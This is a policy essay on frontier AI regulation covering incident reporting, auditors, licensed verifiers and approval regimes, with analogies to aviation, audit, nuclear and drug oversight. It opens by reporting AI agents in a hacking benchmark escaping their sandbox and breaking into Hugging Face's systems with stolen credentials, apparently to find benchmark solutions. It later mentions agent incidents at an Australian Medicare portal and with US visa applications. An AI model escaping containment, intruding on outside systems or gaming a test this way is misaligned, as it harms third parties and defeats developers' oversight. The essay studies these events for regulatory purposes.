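In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI agent finds and exploits software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Hugging Face's investigators found that an agent reached an outside machine and used it to break into the company's systems, apparently looking for the benchmark's solutions. They recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

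Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were its own and said so publicly the next day. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

SB 53 was already in force. Assuming that the models had passed the 10^26 threshold, the four categories apply as follows.

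The incident does not fit the weights category because nobody was hurt. Hugging Face also said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. The incident does not fit the loss-of-control category for the same reason, even though the agents had plainly left the area where OpenAI meant to keep them.

It is a little harder to decide whether the incident counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition includes an attack by an AI agent without meaningful human oversight, and Hugging Face did suffer some harm. But the risk must also meet the same threshold for casualties or property damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The natural reading is that such a risk "materializes" only when harm on roughly that scale occurs, though a prosecutor could argue that any harm is enough if the attack might have gone much further.

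Deception is the only remaining category, and the only one that requires no injury. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, since ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke the models into deceiving their developer. It is less clear whether the models deceived OpenAI at all. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers. That may be deception of Hugging Face, but the statute requires deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer". Breaking out of a sandbox through a technical flaw subverts the developer's controls but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. A prosecutor would need evidence from OpenAI's logs, such as signs that the agents disguised what they were doing.

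On the facts described here, SB 53 did not clearly require a report. If the deception category applied, OpenAI had 15 days to report, until 4 August. Its public announcement on 21 July would not have been enough, because the law requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services. It would have been similarly unclear whether the incident met the New York and Illinois definitions. If those laws had been in force and applied, the deadline would have been 23 July.

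Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would almost certainly have been reportable as a loss of control, with no need to show injury. Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. That allegation is unproven, but if OpenAI already knew enough for a reasonable belief when Hugging Face went public on 16 July, the deadline would have been 19 July.

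OpenAI's best argument under the bill would be that "loss of control" is undefined. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the term in this case because it confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that people gave the model (Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). She is right that the attack doesn't show a model with ambitions of its own, but a regulator needs to know when a model acts outside the limits its developer set, whatever the technical cause. A definition based on those limits would be easier to apply, because logs can show where an agent went more readily than why.

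It is less clear whether European rules required OpenAI to report the incident. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, so the deadline would have been 25 July. However, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one with consequences such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Its duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so OpenAI could have argued that they did not cover the unreleased model.

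### The Medicare portal

In a second case, OpenAI learned in August that its agents had been involved in an incident at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A 72-hour limit would have expired no later than 3 September. The delay would have been within California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August.

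Yet neither limit would have guaranteed that Australia heard about the incident, because SB 53 sends the report to a California office and the FRONTIER Act would send it to the US Commerce Department. The incident provisions in both texts don't require developers to warn an organization attacked by a model, whether in the US or abroad. Officials could pass on a warning, but the developer usually knows which systems its agents touched and what flaws they used. Requiring the developer to tell the victim directly, within the same 72 hours, would fix this without giving the government any new power.

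Jay Clayton, who heads a Trump administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that mandatory reporting was one of the options under review, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and patch its systems. The task force has until 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations.

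### How aviation learns from failure

American aviation separates the people who investigate accidents from those who write and enforce the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and punishes violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order an airline to do anything. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because an investigator inside the regulator would have to judge the regulator's own mistakes. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to the Board's recommendations within 90 days, and federal law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

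Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

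The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 in response to that failure. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license if they reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they have had no other FAA violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

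The AI laws have neither part of this system. California's emergency office can forward a report to other state agencies. Illinois developers must send their reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue them. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive federal reports and could sue for penalties. A company that is unsure whether it must report an event therefore has a reason not to.

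A limited protection for near misses would probably improve reporting. It should exclude incidents that harm outsiders, as aviation's ASRS excludes accidents, so it would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident. It would cover a case in which an agent escaped its sandbox but touched nothing outside it. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, which has thousands of pilots, because anyone who follows the AI industry might guess which of half a dozen companies a report describes. A company can also choose to run a risky test, unlike a pilot who makes an inadvertent mistake. Aviation's separation of the investigator from the regulator would be easier to copy, and an independent board could also examine whether officials had ignored earlier reports.

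### Compliance in 2026

California has a working system for receiving reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers report incidents and submit internal-use summaries, and members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on incidents, which will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

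The public documents are easier to judge. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. That month, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety disclosures, reported that companies' average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Because these scores predate the law taking effect, they are a useful baseline but can't be used to measure what it has changed.

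In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

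Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is a much larger test, though the claims IBTimes UK describes are for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not directly for SB 53's penalties. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he also alleges that the company made misleading statements to consumers and the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

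The gap between 27 and 80 shows how little SB 53's definition covers, but it doesn't by itself prove a breach, since most of those events may have fallen outside that definition. Bonta seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled consumers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than either sum.

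### Can a weak framework satisfy the law?

Critics of disclosure laws argue that a developer can comply by publishing a vague plan and following it. This objection applies to SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could write that it "considers relevant evidence" before release, and regulators would find it almost impossible to show a violation.

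The law may even encourage vague promises. A developer that breaks a promise to stop using any model that fails a certain test owes a penalty, but a competitor that promised only to "review" the result can keep using its model without penalty. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the advantage of ambiguity, because the argument was about what OpenAI had promised rather than whether the model was safe.

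Defenders can reply that publication lets researchers, investors and journalists compare companies, and that a developer that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. These pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. A published promise can also become evidence in court when something goes wrong. Annual audits, which the next section examines, can show whether a company followed its plan, but they will reveal very little if the plan contains no substantive commitments.

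The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks are a better answer. They should make each developer name the result that would count as dangerous, the action it will take in response, and the person who can overrule that action. A developer could still set its thresholds recklessly high, but others could read and criticize them. The requirements should also cover only catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so that no official can use a disclosure rule to influence what models tell people.

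## Independent auditors and licensed verifiers

A company's published safety framework is of limited use if outsiders cannot tell whether the company follows it. Legislators have started to bring in two kinds of outside checkers. Auditors check whether the developer did what its framework says, while verifiers judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable.

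Suppose a developer's safety framework bars the release of any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge. An auditor would find the test records, confirm that the model scored 52 percent, and check that the right executive approved the release. A developer with a poor test and a careless limit could pass this audit every year. A verifier would have to judge whether the test measures the knowledge a weapon-maker would need, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw that knowledge out of the model, and whether 60 percent is a sensible limit.

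### Compliance audits in Illinois and the federal bill

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the only state law that requires an audit, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's whole section on frameworks, which also covers release reports and false statements. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act borrows most of this clause but limits the audit to whether the developer complies with its own framework.

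Under both texts, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs no license, only "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who know frontier model safety. The same auditor can stay for decades, and neither text expressly bars it from also selling the developer consulting services.

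The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, gives the auditor better access than the Illinois text. The Illinois General Assembly granted access to "all materials reasonably necessary", while the federal bill also lists personnel and systems. If the records say monitoring was on when an engineer had switched it off, an auditor limited to documents can't question that engineer. Both texts let the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

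The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Illinois officials are entitled only to the redacted version, even on request. The federal bill is inconsistent, because its general rule gives the office unredacted originals but one clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report on request.

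### Licensed verifiers under section 5

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the harder job of judging adequacy to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which only very large developers have to hire. An organization first applies for a license by sending the Under Secretary a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe and check fixes, how it will keep up with new technology, which subcontractors it will use, and its staff's qualifications.

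To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Expert panels can advise. This is a very demanding standard in a field with no settled test of safety, and a cautious official might refuse every applicant.

A refusal would matter a great deal, because developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first license goes to an IVO that can take on a client. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first such license then followed in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the middle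 of 2029.

Once hired, the IVO can demand timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose confidentiality and security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Its work covers models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

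The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company can't negotiate a softer version before the government sees it. A report delivered on 1 March would lead to these steps:

- By 15 March the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
- Within seven days of that answer, and so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
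- By 31 March the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If new information undermines the report, the IVO has seven days to file a supplement. If the IVO decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check fixes or follow up a significant change in risk.

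The procedure has a large gap because the penalty clause does not mention developers that decline to make a recommended fix. The clause sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for missing a deadline, withholding records or misleading the Under Secretary. A developer could reject every recommendation, receive an opinion that its response is inadequate, publish the result and keep selling the model. The verifier cannot block sales, and nobody else can unless a catastrophe is imminent. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but the phrase appears in a list about supervising IVOs and may refer only to them. Publicity would still put pressure on the developer, and a bad report would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

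### Losing a license

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, it loses its independence, or technology makes its methods obsolete. The most important ground is that models the IVO verified fail, or have failed, to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. In that case, the IVO can keep its license only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make it.

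This gives verifiers a strong reason to find problems, but it may also lead them to list dozens of minor weaknesses so that one will match whatever goes wrong. The exception also fails to protect a verifier that corrects its own mistake. Suppose an IVO approves a model in March, discovers in May that it overlooked a dangerous ability, and reports this at once, and the developer repairs the safeguards within days. The model "failed to achieve" the standard in the meantime, and the developer didn't refuse to act, so on a literal reading the IVO loses its license, although it could have kept it if the developer had refused. Congress should protect a verifier that promptly reports its own mistake.

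Losing its license is almost the only penalty a verifier faces. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in an AI-enabled cyberattack could not sue the verifier at all. A reason for the immunity is that few small organizations could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim. But it also removes a common incentive for auditors to be careful, so the quality of government supervision matters more.

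A government that disliked what a developer's models wrote could abuse the licensing power by threatening the developer's verifier instead of the developer. It would face useful limits, because federal administrative law generally gives a license holder notice and a chance to comply before revocation, and the bill's grounds for revocation all concern catastrophic risk or the verifier's conduct. The ground of obsolete methods is the easiest to abuse, because the field changes so fast that almost any method could be called obsolete.

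### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on independent checks of AI in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but neither bill requires frontier developers to hire either.

The final text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as payment does not depend on the result. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help write the standards.

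Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill originally offered developers much more legal protection than the signed law does. An early version made certification an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would have left the victim to prove that the developer was careless. The signed law has neither provision. It makes an audit to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm, and a court would probably have considered such an audit anyway.

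That change was right, because certification by a body of uncertain quality shouldn't decide whether a victim receives compensation. But it also removed developers' main reason to volunteer for certification, which is now only a mark of quality that might impress customers, insurers and judges.

An earlier version of the bill separated the two jobs of checking more clearly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it had minimum standards for legal compliance and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond them. The signed law drops that division and defines an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. IVOs need expertise in assessing risk, but the law does not require them to decide whether a model is safe enough.

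AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit of this kind without registering. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the subject being audited. Reports must describe what the auditor couldn't see. Auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit, but they can start negotiating for one the day after it ends, because legislators dropped the 12-month ban that was in earlier versions.

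Licensed accountants get easier treatment. The law deems them to meet its independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules, and complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest but much less with testing whether a model can hide its abilities. An estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), made for an earlier version of the bill, put the state's cost of running the register at $5 million to $10 million a year.

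### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both the team and the auditor (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

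The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. This goes a little further than checking whether the company followed its framework, since a company can follow its monitoring plan exactly and still miss an attack. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

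In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see abandoned tests, staff objections and models that are never released, few of which an outsider would see in a two-week review before a release. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and the company can remove them because the arrangement is voluntary.

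| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who sees the findings | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Necessary materials | Public and state officials, redacted | No dedicated body |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer | Materials, staff and systems | Public, redacted; Under Secretary | No dedicated body |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer chooses; payment left to regulations | Materials, staff and systems, unredacted | Under Secretary and developer together; public, redacted | Under Secretary; yearly congressional watchdog report on the market |
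| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any company that wants an audit | Set by contract | The client | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants |
| White House accord | Developer | Unspecified | Committee of the company's board | Nobody |

### The case for regulatory markets

The idea behind the IVO draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules lack democratic legitimacy. They propose that elected governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and private regulators compete to find the best ways to achieve them. The government would license regulators that can show their methods work, and every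 AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of its choice. The government would check the results and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients do badly.

Licensing private regulators is attractive because competition would reward better and cheaper methods of oversight, and a private regulator could pay enough to hire people away from AI companies. It also keeps officials at some distance from individual models, which helps protect free expression. Clark has an interest in the matter because his company would be among those regulated, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

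Critics think companies would shop for the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would see the bad outcomes and revoke that verifier's license. This works for self-driving cars, which crash often enough to produce statistics, but it works badly for catastrophic risk. A lax verifier and an excellent one might both have perfect records for ten years, and a disaster could be the first clear sign of the difference. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods instead of their results, which takes the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

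The market would also be tiny, with perhaps half a dozen very large developers, so an IVO with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to test how governments should pay private regulators. In the model, paying them only when they caught unsafe behavior backfired, because companies adapted to how much effort the regulators made and the regulators had little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying them steadily and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule resembles this, but it works only if someone discovers what the verifier missed.

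Another objection is about democratic control. A verifier under section 5 must decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a laboratory that is good at testing cyber abilities has no special authority to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark would leave such choices to elected governments, but the federal bill largely lets the verifier make them, subject to whatever minimum requirements the Under Secretary writes.

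### Arthur Andersen and the creation of the PCAOB

Financial auditing is the obvious test of a system in which companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. When an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

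Auditors were supposed to police themselves through peer review, in which one large firm examined another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen had also spent decades building a reputation for honesty, which it should have protected according to the standard economic argument.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It requires an independent committee of the board, rather than the managers, to hire and pay the auditor, and it requires the lead partner to change after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects samples of their work and punishes violations. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB,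 and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget.

There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Because some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were subject to inspection with those that were not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2024 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 percent a year earlier. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong, and inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits.

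Inspectors can also be compromised. Senior staff at KPMG, another large firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Andersen's collapse shows why it is hard to revoke a license when few firms hold one. A 2002 conviction for obstructing justice destroyed the firm, and although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, only four large audit firms were left. Prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters that same year, partly because few people wanted the number to fall to three. If the United States had two licensed IVOs, an Under Secretary would hesitate to close either. The FRONTIER Act lets officials examine a verifier's supporting material on request, but does not require regular inspections. It should require them, because officials can issue a warning or a fine after a routine inspection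 far more easily than they can close a verifier after a disaster.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Under the system in place since 2009, Boeing selected and paid these employees, and they reported to Boeing managers.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

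A House committee investigation in 2020 concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

An IVO would be much more independent than Boeing's certifiers, because it would be a separate organization with its own license. But like the FAA, it couldn't ask good questions about changes it didn't know of, and a frontier developer can alter a model's tools or safeguards far more often than Boeing can alter an aircraft. The bill makes the developer grant access "upon request", so the verifier has to know what to request. Requiring developers to tell the IVO about every significant change before it takes effect would solve this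 problem. Embedded evaluators might also notice changes that nobody thought to report, if the company couldn't choose, pay or dismiss them.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviewer

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other power companies spends weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

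INPO is the most encouraging of these cases. Over the following decades, emergency shutdowns fell sharply and the plants ran for much more of the year, although new regulations, better equipment and experience also contributed. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO had influence over the companies because another accident at any plant could have closed the whole industry.

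Shared fate was not enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO complained about poor management for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked best when a regulator could close the plant. But neither body prevented the corrosion that workers discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining.

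The White House accord, under which six companies are meeting to agree on standards, is something like the beginnings of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for AI. A catastrophe at one laboratory would probably bring harsh rules for all of them, so they have a shared interest in preventing one. But American power companies were mostly regional monopolies and could show each other their control rooms without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and each would have good reason to keep the other's engineers out. The accord also lacks the backing of a federal licensing authority that can close a badly run laboratory, the way the nuclear regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant.

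### Who could do the work

As of December 2026, nobody holds an IVO license, because the federal bill is not law and California has not written its criteria. A few specialist nonprofits, including METR and Apollo Research, test frontier models for dangerous abilities or deception. Large accounting firms have the staff and auditing procedures but less experience with such tests. There is no reliable count of people qualified in both testing and auditing, and most of them could earn more at an AI company. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

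METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family that took part in the attack. The findings may still be right, but one of the best-known independent evaluators relied on the company under investigation for both its budget and its main tool, and a smaller organization would have had even less choice. Licensing rules should make developers pay for the necessary computing through a fund they don't control, and should require verifiers to check important findings with a rival developer's model.

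Nobody can yet measure the quality of frontier AI audits, since the first legally required ones are more than a year away. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for frontier safety. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute has proposed a scale of assurance levels that runs from short audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A scale like this would at least let readers see how much work went into a clean report.

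The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59 percent. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment on 473 plants. For about half the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

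The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and catastrophic risk is harder to re-measure than chimney smoke. Even so, the results are strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants developers to choose their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments. Congress could add a common fund, paid for by developers, and a random draw among licensed IVOs with the right expertise. The draw would also protect developers, because an official who could pick the verifier could send a hostile one to a company whose models had annoyed the government. With only two or three IVOs, the draw would have few to choose from, so the first task is to license more without lowering the standard.

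## Permission before training or release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can keep selling a model even after a verifier tells the government that the developer's safeguards are inadequate. A licensing law would make it illegal to train or release a model until the developer had satisfied a public authority. Americans already accept this arrangement for drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors. Neither the European Union nor any American state requires it for frontier models.

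### Where the gate could stand

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires developers to get permission before they proceed. They consider requiring permission to train a model, to offer access to it over the internet, and to release its weights. They give the example of nuclear power, where a company needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it.

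If developers need permission before training, officials must decide before the model exists. They can examine only the developer's plans, such as the size of the run, the security of the data center and the test results that would make the company stop. They would have to base any refusal on a forecast about the model.

Mark and Scher's list leaves out internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Requiring permission for internal use would be awkward, because developers run tests to find out what a model can do, and an authority would have to permit those tests before seeing the results.

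Most proposals would require permission at release, when there is a finished model to examine. If the authority wrongly approves a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can still withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the case for requiring permission is strongest for models whose weights will be published. For these models, the authority would also have to judge what the model can do after a user has removed its safeguards.

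### How drug approval developed

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because it was mislabeled as an elixir, which was supposed to contain alcohol.

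The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The agency had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the maker could start selling.

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, but the law had allowed the company to give thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, and some 20,000 patients took it while the application was pending.

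Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required drug makers to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The agency also gained control over drug experiments on people. Today a company must submit its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days before the first human trial, and the agency can stop the trial.

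Trials then normally go through three phases. The first gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to study safety and dosage. The second tests it on up to several hundred patients, and the third on as many as a few thousand, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Before the third phase, the company and the FDA usually agree on an endpoint, the result the trial will measure, such as deaths within five years. The company pays for all of this. It also bears the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the drug then stays off the market.

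By the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug application. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees in return for committing to deadlines. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. The usual target became ten months, or six for urgent drugs, and review times fell by about half. But the deadlines may have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

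### The evidence on delay

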